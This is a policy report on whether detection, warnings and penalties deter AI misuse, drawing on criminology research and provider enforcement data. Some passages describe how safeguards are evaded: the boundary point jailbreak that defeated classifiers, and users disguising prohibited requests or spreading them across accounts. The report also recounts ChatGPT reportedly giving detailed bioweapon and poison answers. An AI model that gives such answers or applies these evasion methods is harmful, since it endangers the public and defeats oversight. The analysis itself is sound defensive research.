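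The strongest result in favour of severity comes from Italy. In July 2006 the Italian parliament passed a collective pardon that released more than 20,000 prisoners early. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would have to serve the unserved part of the old sentence on top of the new one. Two men convicted of the same crime could therefore leave prison on the same day but face very different penalties for an identical new offence. If one had 6 months left to serve and the other had 30, the second would face two more years in prison because he had started his original sentence later.

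*The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) found that each extra month of expected sentence lowered the probability of reoffending by 1.3 percent. Over the seven months that the study followed the men, this implies an elasticity of −0.74. Longer expected sentences therefore deterred reoffending substantially, though less than detection did in Denmark. The threat in Italy was unusually clear, because each man knew how many months were left on his sentence and had just experienced prison. Criminals usually know little about the penalties for specific crimes, which NIJ gives as one reason harsher laws deter so little.

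### Quick and mild penalties

The penalties in these studies are months or years in prison. A few experiments have tested milder ones, which are closer to what an AI provider can impose. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial with people who had failed to pay court-ordered fines. Some of them faced a high chance of a short stay in jail if they still didn't pay. Nagin reports that the imminent threat of even a short stay made people much more likely to pay, which the criminologists called "the miracle of the cells". The trial is good evidence that a mild penalty can work when it is close and nearly certain. It also shows that increasing severity from almost nothing to a few days in jail can have a large effect, although the research on long sentences might suggest otherwise.

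A probation programme called HOPE, which began in Honolulu, Hawaii, in 2004, applied this principle. Under ordinary probation, an offender could often fail several drug tests without consequence and then go to prison for years. HOPE made punishment more certain and swifter but less severe, with frequent random drug tests and a few days in jail after every violation, usually imposed within days. Judges explained the rules to each probationer in advance.

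Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, randomly assigned 493 probationers to HOPE or to ordinary probation. After a year, 21 percent of the HOPE group had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47 percent of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group failed 13 percent of its drug tests, compared with 46 percent for the other group. Many American courts copied the programme.

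The US government then paid for a larger trial with about 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) found no significant overall reduction in arrests. Poor execution does not seem to explain the failure, because the four sites followed the model fairly closely. Ordinary probation there may already have been stricter than in Honolulu, which would leave HOPE less room to improve on it. The judge who created the programme may also have been unusually persuasive. The larger trial gives little support to the idea that quick and certain penalties will reliably change behaviour wherever a court, or a company, introduces them.

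A change in Uruguay's criminal procedure is weak evidence in the other direction. Under the old rules, prosecutors often had suspects detained before trial, especially repeat offenders. The new rules allow detention only if there is evidence that the suspect might flee, obstruct the investigation or endanger others, so a repeat offender caught stealing may now go free at once. *Randomization Inference for Before-and-After Studies with Multiple Units* (2024) links the change to a rise in crime reports. Making immediate detention less likely may have weakened deterrence, but it also left more active offenders on the streets, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

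### Apprehension, not punishment in general

Reviews of this research agree on the broad pattern. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of decent legal work, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. Anker and colleagues consider Chalfin and McCrary's estimates of the effect of hiring police the most precise available. In those estimates, a 1 percent increase in police is associated with 0.67 percent fewer murders, 0.56 percent fewer robberies and 0.23 percent fewer burglaries. These elasticities are smaller than the Danish one, presumably because 1 percent more police raises the chance of getting caught by less than 1 percent.

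Nagin reached a narrower conclusion in a 2013 review and repeated it in 2017. Punishment requires the police to catch the offender, a prosecutor to bring charges, a court to convict and a judge to impose a sentence. Each step has its own probability, and nearly all the evidence concerns the first. He therefore revised Beccaria's principle to say that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment that follows. He adds that the research does not show whether policies that make prison more certain after an arrest, such as mandatory minimum sentences, deter crime.

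Nagin's narrower claim gives a provider reason to spend more on detecting misuse. Stricter enforcement after detection, such as banning everyone whom reviewers now only warn, might deter more people, but Nagin's claim doesn't cover that and the studies of policing didn't test it.

### From the street to an online service

Even Nagin's narrower conclusion may not apply to AI misuse, because studies of patrols measure two effects together. An officer outside a synagogue raises the chance that a car thief will be punished, but he can also stop the thief from driving away, so the thief may stay away because he expects to fail. This problem matters less for a filter that blocks answers, which combines the two effects in the same way, but it matters a lot for reviews after the fact. The study of the Danish register avoids it, since a DNA match comes too late to prevent the crime, and is the main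 reason to think that detection can deter by itself.

The people in these studies also differ from the most dangerous AI users. Most studies look at street crime, which young men often commit on impulse. In Denmark the effect came mainly from men aged 18 to 23, with no clear effect among those aged 24 to 30. In the first year, first-time offenders had 71 percent fewer reconvictions than they otherwise would have had, compared with 30 percent fewer for men with earlier charges. Anker and colleagues warn against applying their results to the whole population. The findings apply most readily to curious or impulsive AI users, who may resemble young first-time offenders in having little commitment to the act and a good deal to lose.

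Organised offenders are different. *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work* (2025) uses a model of criminal cartels to estimate that imprisonment averts only 9 percent of what it calls cartel potential, partly because members often return to crime. The estimate measures the effect of incapacitation, not fear of punishment, so it doesn't show whether a higher risk of arrest would deter anyone from joining. But it suggests that catching individual members may achieve little if the rest of the group carries on. Similarly, if one account is closed, a team that uses AI for a planned crime can hand the work to a member whose account is still open.

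Researchers have also seldom tested penalties as mild as a ban. Almost every study compares shorter prison terms with longer ones. The mildest penalties in the experiments, a few days in jail, are still much worse for most people than losing access to a chatbot. The trial with unpaid fines fits Nagin's view that extra severity deters most where penalties are light, but no study of ordinary crime has measured the effect of an increase like that from losing an account to facing a credible chance of referral.

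The sizes of the effects do not carry over to AI misuse either. The elasticity of −2.7 comes from young Danish men who had already been charged with a crime and faced real courts, and there is no good reason to expect the same number for people who face a ban. It also applies to a rise in detection from 40 to 45 percent. If a provider goes from catching 1 percent of some kind of misuse to catching 2 percent, the relative increase is much larger, but users may not notice it.

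Displacement is probably the greatest difference. Hot-spot trials found little of it, perhaps because offenders prefer to work on streets they know. Car thieves in Buenos Aires may have moved a few blocks, and some offenders in California seem to have crossed a state border. Switching to another AI service takes minutes. To learn whether a fall in misuse on one service means its users gave up, providers would also have to count misuse on other services, much as Donohue and colleagues counted thefts on the neighbouring blocks.

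## Do people know the risk, and do warnings change what they do online?

The men in Denmark's DNA register knew that the police could identify them. Most people know far less about their chance of getting caught. If a provider doubles its detection rate and no user notices, it will catch more misuse but won't deter any more of it.

Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, tested whether people know how crime is punished where they live. They telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States and asked how certain, severe and swift punishment was in their county for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary. They then compared the answers with official data from the same ten years. Of 20 estimates of the relationship between perceived and actual punishment, two were significantly positive, one was significantly negative,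 and 17 were not significantly different from zero. In 20 tests at the conventional 5 percent level, chance alone produces one significant result on average, so the two positive results are weak evidence that people's perceptions match actual punishment.

Criminals might judge the risk more accurately, since it matters more to them. But *Gary Kleck*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the study, reports no difference in perceived risk between criminals and non-criminals. Individual errors might also cancel out, so that average estimates are higher in strict counties even if most people's estimates are wrong. Kleck and Barnes (2013) looked for this "collective wisdom" in *Deterrence and Macro-Level Perceptions of Punishment Risks*. Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, list that paper among several that found no link between actual and perceived risk.

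Criminologists disagree about how much this matters. Nagin and Apel have argued in several reviews that these studies have serious methodological flaws, and Pickett and Roche reply that it is too early to dismiss the studies. The surveys asked ordinary residents about crimes that few of them would commit, and measured the certainty of punishment, not only of getting caught. Residents have little reason to know how often their county punishes burglars. A burglar who sees a police car outside the house, or a man who has just given a DNA sample, has much better information. People probably learn about risk mainly from what they see and experience, and hardly at all from official statistics.

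### Learning from experience

Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, studied whether offenders revise their estimated risk of arrest based on experience. They used data from a project that followed 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after a conviction, usually for a felony. Researchers repeatedly asked them how likely they were to get caught for various crimes, how many crimes they had committed and how often the police had arrested them. In a Bayesian model, people start with an estimate and adjust it as evidence arrives, but they adjust it less if it already rests on a lot of evidence. Here the evidence was the number of arrests divided by the number of crimes.

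An offender who committed one crime and was arrested for it estimated the risk of arrest 6.3 percent higher than he would have without the arrest. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, a US Department of Justice bulletin on the same project, put the average effect at about 5 percent divided by the number of crimes committed. An arrest after ten crimes raises the estimate only about a tenth as much as an arrest after one. When offenders got away with a crime, their estimates fell.

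A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI misuse. Suppose a man who wants help with a fraud believes at first that the provider catches 30 percent of prohibited requests. He holds this belief about as firmly as if he had already watched 15 attempts. After each attempt of his own, his estimate is

(15 × 0.30 + times caught) / (15 + number of attempts)

His estimate rises to about 34 percent if the provider warns him after his first request and falls to about 28 percent if nothing happens. The gap of about six percentage points is close to Anwar and Loughran's result, if their 6.3 percent means percentage points. After ten requests without consequence, his estimate falls to 18 percent. A warning on the eleventh raises it only to 21 percent, and it would take five warnings in a row to bring it back above 30 percent.

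His estimate falls in the same way if the provider silently flagged all ten requests. This is one argument for refusing openly, although a provider has other things to consider.

The example also shows why a warning should come early. Anwar and Loughran found that experienced offenders responded less to an arrest than inexperienced ones did. The bulletin suggests that some offenders become so sure of their true chance of arrest that another arrest doesn't change their estimate. Learning carried over only partly from one crime to another. An arrest for an aggressive crime such as assault raised offenders' estimated risk of arrest for theft too, though perhaps by slightly less. A provider's warning about scam messages may therefore make a user somewhat more nervous about other misuse.

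A higher estimate of the risk does not always change behaviour. Loughran and colleagues report that among young people who put their chance of getting caught below about 30 percent, perceived risk was unrelated to how much they offended. Between 30 and 90 percent, offending declined steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90 percent it declined much faster. This fits the idea that offenders treat small risks as zero. In the example, the warning after ten unpunished requests would have no effect, because 18 and 21 percent are both below 30 percent.

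*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review written for a US defence project, also gives a threshold of about 30 percent, taken from the criminologist Paternoster. Nobody knows whether the threshold is the same for people who face a ban as for teenagers who face arrest. Tyler also warns against expecting too much from perceived risk in general. In one study of drug laws that he cites, differences in people's estimates of the risk explained only about 5 percent of the variation in drug use.

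People who think the risk is low may still hold back if they are unsure of their estimate. The bulletin reports that, for crimes committed for money, perceived risk more strongly deterred young people who were less certain what the risk was. It suggests that police should vary their patrols unpredictably, which needs no extra officers. An AI provider could similarly announce that it reviews conversations without publishing exactly what triggers a review, but honest users would then also have to guess where the limits are.

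### Warnings to intruders and to the curious

Online experiments can test warnings on people who don't know that anyone is studying them. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up decoy computers for hackers to break into. After an intruder got in, some computers, chosen at random, displayed a banner warning that unauthorised use was prohibited, that the owner monitored the system and that evidence of crime might go to the police. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768.

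The banner made intruders' visits shorter, which is a form of restrictive deterrence, but it did not make them leave at once or come back less often. On repeat visits, it had less effect on the length of the visit if the computer had a fast internet connection, perhaps because those computers were more useful to the intruders.

Two later trials found even less effect. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, describes both and rates the banners "Ineffective". In one, Wilson and colleagues observed 660 compromised computers over seven months. A shorter banner about constant surveillance had no significant effect on whether intruders typed any commands on their first visit, or on whether they returned. In the other, Testa and colleagues recorded 553 intrusions and found that a banner did not significantly change how often intruders looked through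 the files or changed who could open them.

The intruders had good reason to ignore the warning. The researchers let them use each computer for 30 days, so anyone who came back learned that the previous visit had brought no punishment. An AI provider would have the same problem if it showed a warning every time but rarely acted on it.

Warnings worked much better on young men who had not yet done anything wrong. In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) studied whether warnings could keep people away from sexual images of children. They could not legally or ethically offer such images, so they ran a real bodybuilding website in Australia with a fake advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look younger. A program randomly assigned each man who clicked on the advertisement to one of five groups. One group of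 100 went straight to the entrance page of the fake pornography site, while the other four, with 319 men in all, first saw a full-screen warning.

Of the men who saw no warning, 73 percent tried to enter the site. According to CrimeSolutions, 48 percent did so after a warning that the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. A warning that police can trace users through their IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, worked almost as well. The other two warnings, about harm to the viewer or to the women in the pictures, were less effective, but even with the weakest of the four, the share who tried to enter was 62 percent.

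Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, using a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Of the 528 men who clicked on the advertisement, some saw a notice that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. Sixty percent of those who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 43 percent of those who saw the notice alone and 38 percent of those who saw it with an animation of a man's arrest.

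These trials are among the best evidence that a short on-screen warning can deter people. Part of the effect may come from the interruption itself, because the men who saw no warning had one fewer screen to get through. But the warnings about harm interrupted the men just as much and stopped fewer of them, so mentioning police or the law probably made some difference. Neither trial could show whether the men who turned back went to another site instead. Because the sites contained nothing illegal, the trials also cannot show how a determined collector of illegal images would respond.

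The men on the bodybuilding site were probably more like curious AI users, and the hackers more like people with a plan. The men saw the warning before committing themselves, while the hackers had already broken in. A provider that wants to deter curious users should therefore give them a believable warning at their first prohibited request. Prichard and colleagues mention an earlier study in which adolescents rated the warning "police may be called" as less effective than adults did, possibly because the adolescents knew more about technology and didn't believe it.

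### Adverts and fake services

Police have tried to raise perceived risk across a whole market for online crime, the one for booters. These websites sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and customers often use it to knock opponents out of online games. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts that warned people in the UK who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal.

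Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, compared attacks on victims in the UK with attacks on victims in the US, assuming that attackers and victims are often in the same country. They scaled the number of attacks in each country so that June 2016 equalled 100, then measured how steeply it rose. In 2017 the slope was 3.2 in the UK and 5.3 in the US. During the advertising campaign, the US slope rose to 6.8, while the UK slope fell to −0.1, meaning attacks there had stopped growing. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but that their effect disappeared shortly after they ended.

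This was a single campaign, and something else may have held back attacks in the UK during those months. Even if the adverts were responsible, they may not have worked by making people afraid of getting caught. Collier and colleagues argue that they did not observe deterrence in the classical sense. Many people in the booter community believed the attacks were nearly harmless and effectively legal, and the adverts told newcomers otherwise. A similar notice could influence AI users who don't realise that a request breaks the rules or the law. Someone who wants to build a weapon to kill thousands would learn nothing new from it, since he already knows that it is a crime.

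Police also shut down booters, which both frightens customers and makes the service harder to buy. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks then fell by about a third for ten weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which used traffic data from internet providers, found no significant effect on the attacks that reached victims. Collier and colleagues suggest that it missed part of the decline because it covered only October to January and did not allow for the usual rise in attacks around Christmas. They found no consistent effect from news of booter operators' trials and sentences.

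A larger operation began in December 2022, when police seized 49 addresses. Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, but for at most about six weeks. Seizing another 13 addresses in May 2023 had minimal effect, and all of those booters came back, after a median of two days.

The British police also set up fake booters. Customers who registered saw a warning instead of the service, and a few received a visit from the police. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post about the research, argues that such sites can be a powerful deterrent because customers start to worry that the next booter belongs to the police. Criminals looking for an AI model without safeguards could similarly worry that the police are the ones offering it.

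Some evidence suggests that this worry spread. Vu and colleagues collected 1,704 posts from underground forums and 34,438 messages from chat channels, and concluded that the repeated operations had changed how safe users felt and had led some operators to leave the market. Yet the number of attacks recovered within weeks. The police seem to have raised perceived risk among the people who discussed the operations, but not by enough to reduce attacks for long. The people who felt less safe may also not have been the ones who ordered most of the attacks.

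### Lawful users are put off too

Warnings about surveillance also reach people who have done nothing wrong. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed how widely the agency monitored internet use. Penney (2016) found in *Chilling Effects* that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped immediately after the disclosures, and that the longer-term trend worsened as well. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, asked people to rate how likely various search terms were to get them into trouble with the US government, and found that Google searches for the riskier terms declined after the disclosures.

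Reading an encyclopedia article about terrorism is legal, and nearly everyone who does it has an innocent reason. Most people who ask an AI model about poisons or disease outbreaks also have innocent reasons. They may be nurses, students, novelists or worried parents, and many of them would miss out on useful help if they stopped asking. They might also be easier to frighten than a dangerous user, because they have more to lose and less reason to take a risk.

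Suppose 100,000 people ask a model about dangerous germs for innocent reasons and ten ask because they want to hurt someone. If a general announcement about monitoring deters 5 percent of each group, it drives away 5,000 innocent users and, on average, 0.5 dangerous users. A warning that appears only after a clearly prohibited request would affect far fewer innocent people. It would also reach the dangerous user while he is deciding whether to continue, as the adverts did with people searching for booters.

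### What AI users believe about monitoring

No published study appears to have measured how likely AI misusers think they are to get caught, or whether a warning, a ban or news of a referral changes their estimate. There also seems to be no study that compares what members of criminal forums believe about monitoring by AI providers with what they do afterwards, though the work on booters shows that such a study is possible. For now, any claim that monitoring deters AI misuse through fear rests on evidence about other crimes.

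AI companies regularly publish threat reports describing scams, hacking and propaganda campaigns they have found on their services. These reports could raise perceived risk because they give real examples of people who were caught after thinking they were safe. A fraudster who reads that OpenAI closed a network of accounts like his own has more reason to worry than one who has read only the terms of use.

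But the reports will deter only people who hear about them. Most readers of the reports are probably journalists, researchers and security staff. Surveys by Kleck and colleagues suggest that the public can fail to notice even large differences in enforcement. News of trials had no consistent effect on booter customers, although some of them presumably followed it.

Any effect could also wear off. Tyler describes a crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences while it was in the news. Drivers then realised that their chance of getting caught was still low, and drunk driving returned to its earlier level. If a provider publicises its monitoring but catches few people, users will learn this from their own unpunished requests, as the man in the example did. Publicity may help a provider that already catches many misusers, but it can't replace detection for long.

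A threat report can also help readers avoid detection. If a provider explains that it noticed a group because all its accounts sent the same requests at the same time, other groups will know to vary theirs. Providers can limit this by describing who was caught and what happened to them, but not how they were caught.

Even if warnings or reports change what users do, providers could easily misread the result. Vu and colleagues, summarising earlier research on cybercrime forums, write that after police action some users said they had quit, some moved to other sites, and others changed their methods. A provider would see fewer flagged requests in all three cases, even though the users who moved or changed their methods had not given up.

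Suppose users send 1,000 prohibited requests a month and the provider flags 80 percent of them, or 800. After the provider introduces a warning, the number of flags falls to 400. This could be because users now send only 500 such requests and the provider still flags 80 percent. It could also be because users still send 1,000 but now disguise them as fiction or split them into harmless-looking pieces, so the provider flags only 40 percent. The warning has halved misuse in the first case, but in the second it has prevented none and has halved the provider's chance of catching each request.

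A cautious user who disguises a request spends more time and may get a worse answer, just as the intruders who left sooner had less time to do damage. This could noticeably reduce the harm done by someone sending thousands of scam messages, but someone who needs only a few correct answers for a weapon can take the extra time.

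## How likely is an AI misuser to be caught, and what happens then?

Providers publish large enforcement figures, but none of them reveals a misuser's true chance of getting caught.

### Millions of bans, but no detection rate

From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). Its detection rate, the share of all misusers it caught, is unknown because nobody knows how many misusers there were. Anthropic caught about 90 percent of them if 12.7 million accounts broke the rules, but 10 percent if 114 million did.

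The ban total combines bans for weapons, spam and use from unsupported countries, so it isn't a count of dangerous people, and most bans may have nothing to do with weapons. A spammer whose software opens a thousand accounts can add a thousand times as many bans as someone who plans a poisoning from one account. The total can also rise because detection improved, misuse increased or people opened more fake accounts.

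Users appealed about 3.5 percent of the bans, and roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. If the bans nobody appealed were mistaken equally often, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably much lower, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than spammers with spare accounts. Wrongful bans also weaken deterrence. In a model like Becker's, people follow the rules because breaking them raises their risk of punishment. If half of all misusers and 1 percent of lawful users lose their accounts, breaking the rules raises the risk of a ban by 49 percentage points. For a biologist whose lawful questions already carry a 20 percent chance of a ban, it raises the risk by only 30 points.

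*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a guide to estimating how likely people are to misuse an AI system, warns that the cases a provider detects may differ systematically from those it misses. Collecting more cases of the kind the provider already detects doesn't solve this problem. If a provider mostly catches people who ask openly for a poison, poisoners will appear from its records to ask openly. The paper also notes that no third party had yet verified whether AI companies catch particular kinds of misuse.

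Detection is easiest for material that somebody has already identified. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. It produced 84 percent of them by matching files against a list of known illegal images, and only 13 percent with a classifier designed to detect new ones. No comparable list exists for questions about pathogens, so finding a would-be weapon maker depends much more on classifiers and reviewers' judgement.

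OpenAI has disclosed less about its bans. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company's October 30, 2026 announcement omits the number of accounts banned or paused. OpenAI promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but, according to Rijo, did not commit to including the number of bans.

### What tests of the classifiers add

Testers can measure a detection rate because they know which conversations are dangerous. OpenAI published one in April 2025 for the monitor on its o3 and o4-mini models. In about a thousand hours of testing, red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, marked 309 conversations about biological threats as unsafe. The monitor missed four of them, a detection rate of 98.7 percent.

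OpenAI acknowledged that the test did not simulate attackers who try a new approach after a block. Suppose a user makes 50 attempts, and the monitor has an independent 98.7 percent chance of flagging each one. The user has about a 48 percent chance of getting an answer at least once, but the monitor is practically certain to flag most of the other attempts. How soon the provider acts on those flags therefore matters as much as the test result.

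In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described an automated attack called boundary point jailbreaking. The attack sends many altered versions of a request, and the only feedback it gets is whether the classifier flags each one. It got past Anthropic's classifiers and the one that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. But it also set off many flags, so AISI's researchers concluded that providers need to look for patterns across many requests. A provider that closes an account after the first few dozen flags could interrupt such an attack, unless the attacker spreads it over many accounts.

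In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI also compared how long its experts needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours. A longer attack gives the provider more chances to notice it, but AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

False alarms are another reason why detection rates in tests can differ from those in real use. In a 2025 test with artificial attacks, Anthropic's classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations. Suppose a provider has 10 million ordinary conversations and 100 dangerous ones, and its software flags conversations at these rates. It would flag about 96 of the dangerous conversations and 38,000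 harmless ones, or about one real case in every 400 flags. If reviewers tired by false alarms dismiss a third of the real cases, the provider catches only 64 of the 100.

Test conversations may also be easier to recognise than real ones. Red-teamers usually try to get a complete dangerous answer, while a real plotter may need help with only one step that looks like ordinary laboratory work. A high detection rate in tests therefore shows that a provider can catch people who behave like the testers, but not what share of real plotters behave that way.

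Police catch some misusers without any classifier, by requesting the records of people they already suspect. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including 146 for the content of conversations. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 309 requests and disclosed data in response to 209. A user the provider never notices may therefore still leave evidence that helps convict him, unless he uses a service that keeps no records or runs a model on his own computer.

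### From a paused account to life in prison

The mildest penalties have become more varied. The temporary suspension for requesting sexual material involving children lasts 24 hours, and repeated violations can also lead to a report to the police, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end a conversation automatically if a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and it may pause the account if this happens several times. These penalties are quick and mild, like those of the HOPE probation programme, but a larger trial failed to repeat HOPE's early success.

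A ban is a harsher punishment for some teenagers than for adults. Since July 2026, when OpenAI deactivates a child's account for breaking its rules on violence, it has notified parents who have linked their account to the child's. A ban usually doesn't bring the shame that an arrest does, but a message to a parent brings some of it. A 15-year-old who boasts to a chatbot about attacking his school may fear that message far more than losing the account.

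The next step up is a referral, which OpenAI reserves for an "imminent and credible" risk to others. In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had already loosened its criteria, so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. She said OpenAI would now refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, which it banned in 2025 but did not refer. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of how sensitive the automated systems are.

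OpenAI's referrals to the police seem to have risen steeply. It typically made only 15 to 30 a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Some employees wanted to alert the police more often, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals, a pace of over 800 a year and more than 26 times the earlier number. A lower threshold for referral is one likely reason, but the number of users or threats may also have grown. If the threshold explains most of the rise, detected users became more likely to face the police, even if OpenAI was no better at detecting them.

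Legal duties strongly affect what providers report. US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. No general US law requires providers to report a user who asks how to make a biological weapon.

Prosecution can bring the heaviest penalties. Under US federal law, anyone who develops, produces or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life, as can anyone who attempts, threatens or conspires to do so. Possessing an agent in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies can bring up to ten years in prison, even without proof of a planned attack. The UK's Biological Weapons Act 1974 also allows life sentences. But asking a chatbot about a pathogen is not usually a crime by itself. Prosecutors need evidence of intent, and often of some step beyond asking, such as an attempt to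 buy the organism.

The punishment jumps from a lost account to many years in prison, with little in between. A would-be weapon maker's risk of prison depends largely on whether the provider refers him to law enforcement.

### Banned, but not reported to the police

A Wall Street Journal investigation published on July 25, 2026 described how OpenAI had made that decision. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reports that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, and that some received detailed answers. Experts in biology and counterterrorism who later read the exchanges judged that some of the answers could be used in a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the police.

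It is unclear how many of the hundreds of users in the investigation meant harm and how many were testing the model's limits. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons, according to Pearl (2026), *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. At least one case looks more serious. According to *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian news report on the investigation, a user who had received an explanation of how to prepare the poison ricin then reportedly mentioned wanting to kill his parents.

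OpenAI replied that it does refer cases that meet its test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. The article adds that users sent similar requests to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

Requiring a threat to be imminent before referring it to the police makes sense when someone threatens to shoot somebody tomorrow. It works much less well for biological weapons, because making one could take months or years, and a plotter is likely to ask for help long before an attack is close. If reviewers wait until a credible plan is also imminent, they may refer him only when the police have little time left, or never, if he stops using the service after the difficult part. A separate threshold for mass-casualty weapons could drop the imminence requirement and be based instead on evidence of intent, technical progress and attempts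 to get materials.

One reason to set a high threshold for police referrals is that most people who ask about poisons are harmless, and a police visit can frighten or humiliate them. Frequent referrals would also discourage novelists, students and researchers from asking lawful questions. The burden on the police is a weaker objection for biological weapons, since a few hundred cases a year across many countries is not many. The risk of accusing innocent people is a stronger objection, but it is a better reason to review cases carefully before referring them than to report nobody.

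The decision to refer a case matters because the chance of arrest is a product of several probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider detects half of the people planning a biological attack, reviewers recognise 80 percent of those as dangerous, the provider refers 5 percent of the recognised cases, and half of the referrals lead to an arrest. The chance of arrest is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1 percent. Perfect detection would raise it to 2 percent, while referring half of the recognised cases would raise it to 10 percent.

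Nagin's conclusion about certainty concerns being caught by the police, so it is weak evidence that a provider would deter more misuse by detecting more misusers if it still only bans them.

Legislators have proposed new duties for companies. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would establish crisis protocols for chatbot conversations that involve violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). In the US, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced the same month, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological threats. The most serious cases would have to reach congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to CybersecAsia. Reporting an incident may not require reporting the user, so the effect on deterrence would depend on whether suspicious conversations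 count as incidents.

### Harsher sentences for crimes that use AI

Other US officials have tried to increase severity. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, announced that federal prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where AI made a crime significantly more dangerous. She said the Justice Department would ask for changes to the sentencing rules if the existing ones fell short. She compared AI to firearms, since criminals who use firearms have long received harsher sentences. The policy did not raise the maximum penalty for any crime. Monaco left office when the administration changed in January 2025, and it is unclear whether prosecutors still follow the policy.

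Her comparison with guns is a better argument for longer sentences than for the claim that they deter crime. Project Exile, which brought longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, showed no sign of deterring anyone. A longer sentence may still be just if AI lets a criminal hurt more people, and it is harder for him to reoffend while he is in prison.

Congress has considered a similar approach to fraud. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* in the House on November 25, 2025. An earlier version from November 2024 never became law, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct. The new bill went to the House Judiciary Committee, and there is no sign that it has moved further. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

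According to *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2025), the bill would raise maximum fines for AI-assisted mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering to between $1 million and $2 million, with maximum prison terms of 20 to 30 years. Federal law already allows 20 years for mail fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and 30 for bank fraud, so the bill seems to add more to the fines than to the prison terms. Many fraudsters could never pay a $2 million fine, which makes them judgment-proof in Shavell's sense.

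Dunn argued that the consequences should be "severe to match the crime", according to Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud*. Lieu pointed out that AI has made it easier to become a scammer and that the losses can ruin victims. A special penalty for using AI could also persuade some fraudsters to stop using it, which would help potential victims if AI allows one person to deceive thousands. That benefit will shrink as AI is built into ordinary office software, because nearly every fraud will then qualify for the higher penalty.

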